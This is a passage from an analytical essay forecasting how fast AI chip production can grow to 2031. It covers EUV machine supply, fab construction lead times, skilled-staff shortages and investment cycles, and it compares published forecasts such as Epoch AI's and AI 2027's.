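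Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, builds on Patel's estimate. It calculates that EUV machines could produce 780–870 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. It forecasts that AI data centres will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031. That growth would take roughly 40% of EUV capacity over the period, which seems achievable but is far more than AI used in 2025.

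Chipmakers could also make AI chips without EUV. Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, suggested that old 7 nm fabs, which can use DUV machines, might supply another 50–100 GW. Dylan Patel thought this possible if computing became valuable enough, but unlikely, because older chips fall further behind newer ones in real use than their raw speed suggests. He said Nvidia's Blackwell chips can run some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation. However, both generations come from the same process family, so that gain came from networking, memory and chip design, and some of it might carry over to new chips made at 7 nm.

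### Building a fab and starting it up

Cleanroom space may limit chipmakers before EUV machines do. According to Longport, Dylan Patel named cleanrooms as the main constraint on wafer production in 2026 and 2027 and expected equipment to become the bottleneck later.

Fabs built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 took about 2.5 years to construct, and Epoch AI estimates about three years for TSMC's fabs in Arizona. Neither figure includes planning and permits. Federal environmental reviews alone averaged about 4.5 years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to be less of an obstacle now. It estimates that a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years overall, so a company that decided to build one in December 2026 would get significant output around 2031.

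Adding machines to an existing fab is faster than building a new one. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years, including 12–18 months for ASML to deliver the equipment. That leaves 6–12 months to install it and reach good yields. TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab allows a similar period between installation and volume production.

Estimates of how long it takes to bring a fab into production can differ by a year or more, partly because some measure the time to the first wafers and others the time to full production. The difference matters because a fab that raises its share of working dies from 50% to 85% gets 70% more chips from the same number of wafers.

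Owners in a hurry can build data centres much faster than usual. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years was typical. Amazon has built some data centres in eight months. A fab's owner can also speed up construction, and can start on permits before the money is in place, but the machines still take time.

Suppose the building takes 30 months, and the machines take 18 months to arrive and another nine to install and test. If the owner orders the machines in month 12, they arrive when the building is ready, and production starts in month 39. If construction takes only 15 months, production still can't start before month 27, even if the owner orders the machines on the first day. Finishing the building even sooner wouldn't help, because the machines don't arrive until month 18. A chipmaker can start production earlier only by building cleanrooms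 or ordering machines before it is sure it needs them.

### Skilled staff

In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (2025), Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt concluded that AI chip manufacturing could plausibly expand significantly from current levels over the next decade, but that shortages of skilled people make a cumulative computing capacity of more than 10³⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) by 2034 unlikely. They think this makes some near-term scenarios for transformative AI less likely.

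This limit is far above what chips could reach at the current growth rate. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 10³⁶ operations would take 32 trillion H100s a full year. If each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the 30 GW of AI data centres at the start of 2026 would hold the equivalent of about 20 million. If that stock kept growing 2.3× a year, as Epoch AI projects, the chips could together perform about 1.4 × 10³³ operations by the end of 2034, or about 1/700 of the limit. Reaching 10³⁶ would require the stock to grow about fivefold every year for nine years. The finding is therefore evidence against an explosive expansion of chip production, but not a reason to expect growth to fall below its current rate.

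Training time puts a tighter limit on growth in any one year. As an invented example, suppose a new engineer needs two years of training on the job, and every four experienced engineers can train one newcomer at a time. The skilled workforce then grows by 25% every two years, or about 12% a year. If every two engineers could train one newcomer, it would grow by about 22% a year. Raising pay would help a company grow faster only by drawing experienced engineers from other chipmakers, which wouldn't increase the industry's total skilled workforce.

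CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says that for many fab jobs it is harder to find people with experience of the specific work, and to keep them in demanding conditions, than to find people with enough formal education. More university places would therefore solve only part of the staffing problem.

Estimates of the staff shortage in the United States vary widely. *Billions of Investment in Advanced Chips, but Who Will Build Them?* (Agrawal, 2025) gives a projection of 67,000 unfilled jobs by 2030, while the headline figure in the Washington Examiner's *157,000 workers short* is more than twice as high. Neither number converts easily into lost wafers, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan and South Korea. AI might take over some of the work. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, written by someone who has spent more than three years building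 and deploying AI in fabs, gives a guess that even human-level AI would raise the industry's growth rate by only 20–30%, for instance from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%.

### Epoch AI's argument that lead times lengthen

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that larger investments in computing projects take longer to go from planning to use, and argued that this will slow the growth of AI companies' computing power.

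| What a company has to do | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have an existing fab upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new leading-edge fab built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

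Lead times alone wouldn't slow growth if investors committed to several rounds of expansion at once. Epoch AI assumes they won't, because the sums are huge and the returns uncertain. Instead, investors would fund perhaps a tenfold expansion, wait to see whether the resulting products justified it, and only then fund the next one. Computing power would grow about 2.2× a year if each tenfold round took three years, 1.8× if it took four, and 1.6× if it took five.

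Epoch AI's best guess was that lead times lengthen by about a year for every tenfold increase. It estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion of computing equipment and that this was growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Epoch AI said the effect could be smaller, because investors might find ways to judge returns earlier or companies might pay to shorten the wait. The argument applies to a company's total computing power, so its largest training run could grow faster for another year or two by taking a larger share.

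### Lead times in 2025 and 2026

So far there is little sign of the slowdown. By Patel's figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW to 2 GW in 2025, and in March 2026 Patel expected it to reach at least 6 GW by the end of the year. Both the 3.3× growth in 2025 and the expected growth of at least 3× in 2026 are well above the 2.2× trend that Epoch AI thought would be hard to sustain. Epoch AI counted dollars and Patel counts electrical power, but newer chips do more computing per watt, so the amount of computing would have grown faster than the gigawatts. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity also kept growing about 2.5× a year.

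Lead times seem to have lengthened, as Epoch AI predicted, but many investors haven't waited for results. Patel says a large part of Google's $180 billion capital budget for 2026 is for later years, including data centres for 2027 and deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Chipmakers are likewise interested in ordering ASML's machines for 2029 and 2030. Companies that commit to new investments before they know how the last ones turned out can keep growing despite long lead times, but they risk an expensive mistake.

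Anthropic behaved more as Epoch AI expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was wary of buying so much computing that a revenue shortfall could bankrupt the company. Revenue then grew faster than planned, and Patel says Anthropic had to look for capacity at short notice from providers it would previously have avoided. Some AI companies were paying $2.40 an hour for H100s that cost about $1.40 an hour to own and run. Epoch AI gives little weight to the drawbacks of waiting for proof of demand when rivals are growing this quickly.

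The longest lead time in Epoch AI's table, for building new fabs, has barely affected chip production so far. At $50 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 6 GW would be worth $300 billion, the level at which Epoch AI expected AI companies to need new fabs. The industry reached that level largely without them, because TSMC had idle lines and AI chip designers could take wafers from phone and PC makers. Patel argues that this source is now nearly exhausted. Most of the capacity that TSMC is paying for in 2026 won't produce wafers until 2028 or 2029, so growth could slow before then even if investors remain willing to spend.

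Some forecasts already include a slowdown. Patel expects OpenAI's capacity to double in 2027, after tripling in 2026. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth in worldwide AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, will slow from about 2.2× a year today to 1.25× a year by 2031, mainly because of EUV.

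## What past growth implies about the fastest possible growth

Forecasts of a slowdown assume that chipmakers are nearing a limit. Past growth rates are evidence of where that limit lies, but their interpretation depends on whether demand or supply was holding growth back at the time.

### Lower bounds and short-run ceilings

Growth in a year when demand limited production is only a lower bound on what was feasible, and sometimes that bound is too low to be useful. For example, TSMC shipped 22% fewer wafers in 2023, but it could have shipped more.

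Growth in a supply-limited year is a short-run ceiling, the most that a factory's owner could achieve with the capacity that earlier investment had paid for. Growth could have been faster if the owner had ordered more machines and buildings several years before, so the growth rate depends on past investment decisions as well as physical limits.

Growth during recoveries needs to be treated separately because part of it comes from using idle capacity. If a factory adds 5% to its capacity while utilisation rises from 80% to 100%, output grows by 31% (1.05 × 1.25). The factory can't repeat this the next year because only the 5% came from expansion, so using 31% as a lower bound on sustainable growth would be a serious error.

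The table applies these distinctions to the main periods since 2017.

| Period | Product | What held growth back | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | Memory | Supply | Unclear (revenue rose 61%, then 27%) |
| 2019 | Memory | Demand | Positive, though revenue fell 33% |
| 2020–2022 | TSMC wafers | Mostly supply, clearest in 2021 | 23%, 15%, 8% |
| 2023 | TSMC wafers | Demand | −22% |
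| 2024–2025 | TSMC wafers | Demand at first, with idle lines filling up | 8%, 16% |
| 2024–2025 | CoWoS packaging capacity | Supply | 159%, 87% |
| Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | TSMC wafers | Supply at 3 nm, demand at many older nodes | About 8% (annual rate) |
| 2026 | DRAM bits | Supply | Mid-20s |

Some of these labels are debatable. TSMC may have had spare capacity at the start of 2020, so part of that year's 23% growth could have been a recovery. The 2021 shortage is clearer, because customers were paying in advance for capacity.

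There is strong evidence that supply limited AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips had risen about 30% by May. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), also from Epoch AI, found that demand for tokens, the units of text that AI models process, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

Growth during a supply shortage is a poor guide to how fast chip production can grow in the long run, as two such periods at TSMC show. Its shipments grew by 15% in 2021 but at an annual rate of only about 8% from late 2025 to mid-2026, although its customers had far more money in the second period. TSMC had cut its investment in 2023 and 2024, so it had fewer new fabs ready. The comparison is imperfect because the 8% includes older processes that lacked orders, but the slower growth is unlikely to mean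 that chipmaking had become physically twice as hard to expand.

The chip industry hasn't tried several years of all-out investment, so past growth doesn't show how fast output could grow after it. Epoch AI estimated this in a 2024 study of whether AI training could keep scaling until 2030. It found that from 2014 to 2023 TSMC's capex grew about 15% a year and its wafer capacity about 8%. Applying the same ratio, Epoch AI calculated that capex growth of 50% a year could raise wafer capacity by 27% a year.

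There's no strong reason for that ratio to stay constant. The historical figures also fit a rule in which the capex needed per wafer of capacity rises about 6.5% a year (1.15 ÷ 1.08). Under this rule, capex growth of 50% a year would eventually raise capacity by about 41% a year (1.50 ÷ 1.065). In the first few years, capacity would grow much more slowly than either estimate. The spending would also be hard to fund, since TSMC's capex budget would rise from about $62 billion in 2026 to $470 billion in 2031, more than two and a half times its 2026 revenue.

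### A range for one, three and five years ahead

A forecast of AI chip output needs separate assumptions for advanced wafers, AI's share of them, and computing power per wafer. The low case below assumes that investment accelerates only a little. The high case is meant to be close to the fastest growth possible without a manufacturing breakthrough.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
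| Growth in advanced wafers per year | 15% | 20% | 30% to 2029, then 40% |
| AI's share in 2027 | 35% | 40% | 45% |
| AI's share in 2029 | 40% | 55% | 75% |
| AI's share in 2031 | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Growth in computing power per wafer per year | 15% | 25% | 35% |

"Advanced" means 5 nm and below. The wafer rates for the first three years are based on the 15–25% that new and converted capacity probably added to TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025, and on the company's plans for 2 nm. The high case allows faster growth from 2030 because fabs that companies decide to build now could be running by then. The performance rates cover the range of estimates for 2025.

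All three cases start with AI using 30% of advanced wafers in 2026. This is a guess between the 20% that AI almost certainly uses and its nearly 60% share of 3 nm wafers.

| AI computing power produced (2026 = 1) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 2029 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 14 |
| 2031 | 6.1 | 15 | 51 |
| Average growth per year to 2031 | 1.4× | 1.7× | 2.2× |
| Advanced wafers in 2031 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.3 |

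Production has recently grown about 2.5× a year, and only the high case keeps up that pace in 2027. In the middle case, growth slows from 2.0× in 2027 to about 1.6× a year in 2030 and 2031. Wafer output and computing power per wafer each grow at a constant rate, so the whole slowdown comes from AI's share, which can't keep rising as quickly.

Memory supply could keep growth in 2027 below the middle case, in which AI uses 60% more advanced wafers that year. AI would also need 60% more HBM if the ratio of HBM to advanced wafers stayed the same. If memory makers process 10% more DRAM wafers, HBM's share of them would have to rise from a little over a fifth to about a third. An HBM wafer yields only a third as many bits as an ordinary DRAM wafer, so total DRAM bit output would grow by about 1% before any gain from denser processes. SK Hynix expects growth in the mid-20s in percentage terms, so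 memory makers are probably planning a smaller shift to HBM.

EUV machines could only just support the five-year high case. If ASML kept raising its output by 30% a year until 2031, the average number of machines in use would be about 3.2 times the 2026 number. To make 4.3 times as many wafers, each machine would then have to process about a third more, for example 100 wafers an hour instead of 75. Chip designs also could not use many more EUV layers.

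AI's starting share of advanced wafers also matters. If it was only 20% in 2026, the high case for 2031 would be 77 instead of 51, because AI designers would have more wafers to take from other buyers.

The one-year range is the most reliable because almost all the factories that will make chips in 2027 already exist or are nearly finished. A sudden rise in spending could do little except fill idle lines, raise yields and displace other customers' orders. The five-year range is less reliable because it depends on decisions that companies haven't made yet.

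### What sales growth in 2026 would imply instead

WSTS forecasts that chip revenue will grow by 127% in 2026, to 2.27 times the 2025 level. If wafer output grew at that rate every year, it would be 12 times as high after three years and 60 times as high after five, compared with 4.3 times after five years in the high case above. A 60-fold increase would need about 18,000 EUV machines at today's speeds, and ASML sold 48 in 2025.

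The error grows if the forecaster then accounts for AI's rising share and better chips. With the middle assumptions for both, AI computing power would grow about 370-fold by 2031 instead of 15-fold.

Most of the 2.27× growth in chip sales came from higher memory prices. Its similarity to the 2.5× growth in AI computing power is therefore a coincidence, and neither number is evidence for the other.

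TSMC's total wafer shipments are an equally poor guide, because they include wafers made with many old processes that AI chips don't use. Shipments grew by an average of about 7% a year from 2019 to 2025, a rate that would raise output only 1.4-fold in five years.

### Published forecasts

Four forecasts use different methods. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected each component of AI chips separately. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario about rapid AI progress, multiplied the total area of AI chips by their computing power per unit of area. Europe 2031 added a year to a newer forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. The energy research firm Enverus looked at how much of the world's EUV capacity AI would use.

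| Forecast | Growth assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | AI chips 30–100% a year, advanced wafers 5–20% | Enough chips by 2030 for one training run to use 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20–400 million) |
| Dean, 2025 | AI chip area 65% a year, efficiency 35% | World stock of 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 |
| Europe 2031, 2026 | Stock 2.2× a year, slowing to 1.25× by 2031 | AI data centres of about 370 GW by 2031 |
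| Enverus | AI's share of EUV use rises from 20–25% in 2025 to about 30% in 2030 | 25 GW of AI chips made in 2030 (range 18–35 GW) |

Epoch AI (2024) expected advanced wafer output to grow by 5–20% a year, but it grew by 40–54% in 2025, depending on how wafer prices changed. The number of wafers used for AI chips more than doubled, which also exceeded the top of Epoch AI's range for AI chip production. Epoch AI had based its wafer forecast on long-run capacity growth, so it missed how much output TSMC could gain by filling idle lines.

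Its packaging forecast was more accurate. TSMC had announced plans to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and analysts' estimates imply growth of about 63% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. Growth was faster than planned in 2025 and slower in 2026.

The result for 2030 still looks plausible. Epoch AI assumed that one company could get about a fifth of the world's chips, so 100 million H100-equivalents for one developer would mean a world stock of about 500 million. Reaching that by the end of 2030, from about 20 million at the end of 2025, would take growth of 1.9× a year, less than the tripling that Epoch AI estimates for 2025.

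In AI 2027 (2025), Dean expected companies to make AI chips equivalent to 11 million H100s in 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the first three quarters add up to 9.7 million, and Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives about 4.5 million for the fourth. The total of 14.2 million is 29% above the forecast. Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, but the total should be more accurate.

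Dean's forecast for the world stock looks closer, at 18 million against about 20 million, but only because two errors partly cancelled out. He started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI's later estimates add up to about 7 million, so he underestimated growth in 2025 by more than the 2 million gap suggests. If production grows another 2.5× in 2026, the stock will reach about 55 million by the end of the year. He forecast 40 million.

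His electricity forecast was also wrong. He expected AI data centres to need 15 GW in 2025, half the figure Europe 2031 gives for the start of 2026.

Dean's most instructive mistake was to think that wafer supply was very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028. He thought so because AI used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2023 and some lines were running at only 70% of capacity. If AI's share doubled every year, it would reach 12% in 2025, almost exactly what Epoch AI later estimated. But Nvidia, Google and Amazon then moved to 3 nm at about the same time, and that process ran short in 2026. Dean's figure combined the two processes, so it could not show a shortage in only one of them.

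**Europe 2031 and Enverus.** It's too early to check these forecasts, but they can be compared with the range above. Europe 2031 reports that the AI Futures Project now expects 300 GW of AI computing by 2030, down from an earlier forecast of 435 GW. The group lowered its long-run forecast even though growth in 2025 was faster than it had expected. That makes sense if the faster growth used up idle production lines and spare wafers sooner.

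Europe 2031 forecasts a rise from 300 GW to about 370 GW in 2031, an addition of roughly 70 GW. That is close to the low case. At Dylan Patel's figure of about 61,000 advanced wafers per gigawatt, and assuming the world makes 4.6 million advanced wafers in 2026, the low, middle and high cases add about 70, 110 and 260 GW in 2031. The forecast isn't independent evidence that growth will slow, because it comes from fitting an S-shaped curve, which builds in a slowdown whatever chipmakers do.

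Enverus's 25 GW probably counts only the chips' rated power, since its 2023 figure of 1.2 GW is close to the 1.1 GW implied by Epoch AI's chip counts. According to Epoch AI, whole data centres draw roughly twice as much, so 25 GW of chips would fill about 50 GW of data centres. The forecast is still low, because it implies that production will grow by only about 26% a year from the roughly 8 GW of chips sold in 2025.

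The main reason is that Enverus expects AI's share of EUV use to rise only slightly, to 30% in 2030. That is hard to believe unless demand for AI chips weakens, because SemiAnalysis expects AI to take 86% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2027. If AI's share doubled to 60%, the same number of EUV machines could make 50 GW of chips.

### Why growth could be faster than the record suggests

Buyers are now willing to pay far more than at any time in the industry's past. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean point out in their essay that one year of Nvidia's revenue almost matches what the five largest makers of chip equipment spent on research and capex over 25 years. In most of the periods in the table, buyers offered chipmakers and their suppliers far less.

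A similar argument has been made about gas turbines, which can power data centres. The three largest makers expected to sell about 100 GW of turbines over five years for $100 billion, and were investing about $5 billion a year across all their divisions. If data centre owners paid twice the price, the extra $100 billion would cover 20 years of that investment. The owners could afford it because power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost.

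TSMC has already responded to higher demand by increasing construction, not just spending. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, it built or converted nine fab phases (sections of a factory that can start up separately) a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. Most of the output will come later. If all fab phases were the same size and adding four a year had made TSMC grow 10% a year, adding nine would raise growth to about 22%.

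In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency similarly thinks that bottlenecks have made the most aggressive near-term scenarios for AI less likely, but that investment in chip and energy equipment could allow a higher path after 2030.

Other industries have grown much faster than chipmaking. Epoch AI's 2024 study gives three examples of peak growth:

| Technology | Period | Growth per year | Total growth |
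|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 1980–1987 | 2× | about 130-fold |
| Solar power installation | 2001–2010 | 1.5× | about 40-fold |
| Human genome sequencing | 2008–2015 | 3.3× | about 4,300-fold |

Solar is the most useful comparison, because it also depended on factories that process silicon. It grew 50% a year for nine years, faster than wafer production grows in the high case. But solar started from a tiny base, and its factories didn't need anything as hard to make as an EUV machine. Genome sequencing grew largely because each machine improved, so it compares better with growth in computing power per wafer than with growth in the number of wafers.

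A government could also treat chips as a wartime priority. American factories built roughly 6,000 aircraft in 1939 and 96,000 in 1944, growth of about 75% a year. Much of this growth came from converting car plants and hiring people who had been out of work since the Depression. The equivalent for chips would be to take wafers from phone makers, which AI chip designers are already doing by paying more.

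Unlike buyers, a government could speed up permits, promise to cover losses if demand collapsed, and make rival companies expand at once. These measures would help most by speeding up construction and making suppliers more willing to invest. They would do less to increase the supply of the precision optics that ASML needs, at least for the first few years. Aircraft production is therefore good evidence that a determined government can greatly speed up an industry's growth, but weak evidence that advanced chip output could grow 75% a year.

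### Whether AI could speed up chip production

An engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States guesses that AI would raise growth in advanced chip capacity only from 14% a year to about 17–18% over the next two or three years. The engineer assumes that AI can do all digital office work at ten times human speed, and expects no more growth than this even if capable humanoid robots were also available.

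After three years, capacity would be only 8–11% larger than without the AI. The argument is that the delays come from physical processes rather than thinking. A wafer spends months in the fab, and engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail because they can't simulate thousands of interacting steps well enough. New concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, and seven to nine including installation.

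The engineer says in one place that ASML ships about 65 EUV machines a quarter and in another that it makes about 65 a year. That yearly figure is roughly right for 2026, while 65 a quarter would be more than five times what ASML sold in 2025. Using the yearly figure strengthens the argument, because it means machines are scarcer. But the engineer also treats this output as hard to raise quickly, and ASML is considering a capacity of about 110 low-NA machines for 2028 without help from such an AI. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML raise output from 65 to more than 200 machines a year within two years.

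A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only two or three years. New fabs take four to five years, so hardly anything could raise their number much in that time. The estimate is a reasonable guess about the short run, but the engineer was asking about the next decade, and the evidence doesn't support a small effect over that period.

Capacity is also too narrow a measure. If AI helped engineers raise the share of chips that work from 70% to 80%, the same number of wafers would supply 14% more working chips with no added capacity. That would exceed the entire gain in the engineer's estimate.

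The delays that AI can't remove add up to less than the time a fab takes today. Suppose concrete takes a month, assembling and installing machines takes nine, and engineers need four rounds of test wafers at three months each. Those steps take 22 months in total, even if none overlap. Real projects also wait for permits, suppliers and other projects, but AI might shorten some of those waits.

Fast growth depends heavily on short lead times. If a fab takes *L* years to build and capacity grows at a yearly rate *g*, companies must already have committed to new capacity equal to (1 + *g*)^*L* − 1 times existing capacity, ignoring retirements.

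| Growth in capacity per year | Commitments with a lead time of 4.5 years | Commitments with a lead time of 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 times existing capacity | 0.4 times |
| 40% | 3.5 times | 1.0 times |
| 100% | 22 times | 3 times |

With today's lead times, doubling output every year would mean planning or building 22 times the industry's present capacity to meet uncertain demand. With two-year lead times, growth of 40% a year would require smaller commitments than 20% does now. If AI cut lead times to two years, it could raise growth by far more than 20–30%, provided the makers of machines and materials also sped up.

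Whether they could depends partly on how scarce skilled people are. The Samsung engineer thinks the shortage of technicians is fixable, because basic training takes only 8–10 weeks and a full qualification two years. He or she also says robots would add little to fabs that already run almost automatically. But Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt expect skilled staff to be one of the main limits on expansion. If they are right, an AI that did most engineers' work would remove a serious bottleneck, and the engineer's estimate would be too low. Robots might also help more outside the fab, in construction and in the factories of ASML's suppliers.

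Forecasters who expect much faster AI progress don't necessarily expect a quick effect on chips. In AI 2027, superhuman AI systems arrive by the end of 2027, but Dean expects AI-designed chips to raise the average efficiency of that year's chips only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, a 9% gain, and doesn't assume AI will speed up the fabs.

The effect is much larger in Dwarkesh Patel and Dean's explosive-growth scenario, in which AI automation has the whole economy growing 30% a year by 2035 and the leading AI company adds a gigawatt of data centres every week from 2036. The scenario shows that a small effect by 2029 is compatible with a very large one in the 2030s, but it isn't evidence that such growth will happen, because Patel and Dean chose the numbers to explore what such a world would require.

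The engineer's guess is probably about right for the number of advanced wafers in the next two or three years, and too low for the number of working chips. It is weak evidence about 2031 and later. AI that shortened lead times across the whole supply chain could push growth above the high case, and we can't estimate how far above from any past year in the industry.

### Why growth could be slower than the record suggests

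The fastest growth rates in the record come from products that started small or took capacity from others. The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US$1.5 trillion by 2030* reports that TSMC expected demand for AI accelerator wafers to rise 11-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 82% a year. Its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity was to grow by 25% a year, or 2.4-fold over the same four years. The remaining factor of 4.5 has to come from AI taking a larger share of capacity. A share of 30% could not rise 4.5-fold again, because it would reach 135%.

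Money could also limit growth. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. It calculates that if the leading AI companies come to use most of the world's chips, spending would have to more than double every year to keep their computing power growing 4× a year, even as computation gets cheaper. After five doublings, spending would equal about a third of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

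A slump could interrupt growth long before that. In the early 2000s, turbine makers expanded because they expected a boom in electricity demand, which then collapsed and nearly bankrupted some of them. Something similar has happened to memory makers and TSMC. In the other scenario by Dwarkesh Patel and Dean, AI investment crashes around 2029 and grows only 5% a year from 2032.

Even a short slump would greatly lower the five-year range. If wafer output grew by 20% in three of the five years and not at all in the other two, it would reach 1.7 times its 2026 level instead of 2.5 times. Companies that had lost money would also order fewer machines, which would reduce the maximum growth rate for several years after demand recovered. That happened after 2023, and it is why the industry will probably grow much more slowly than the fastest rate it could sustain.
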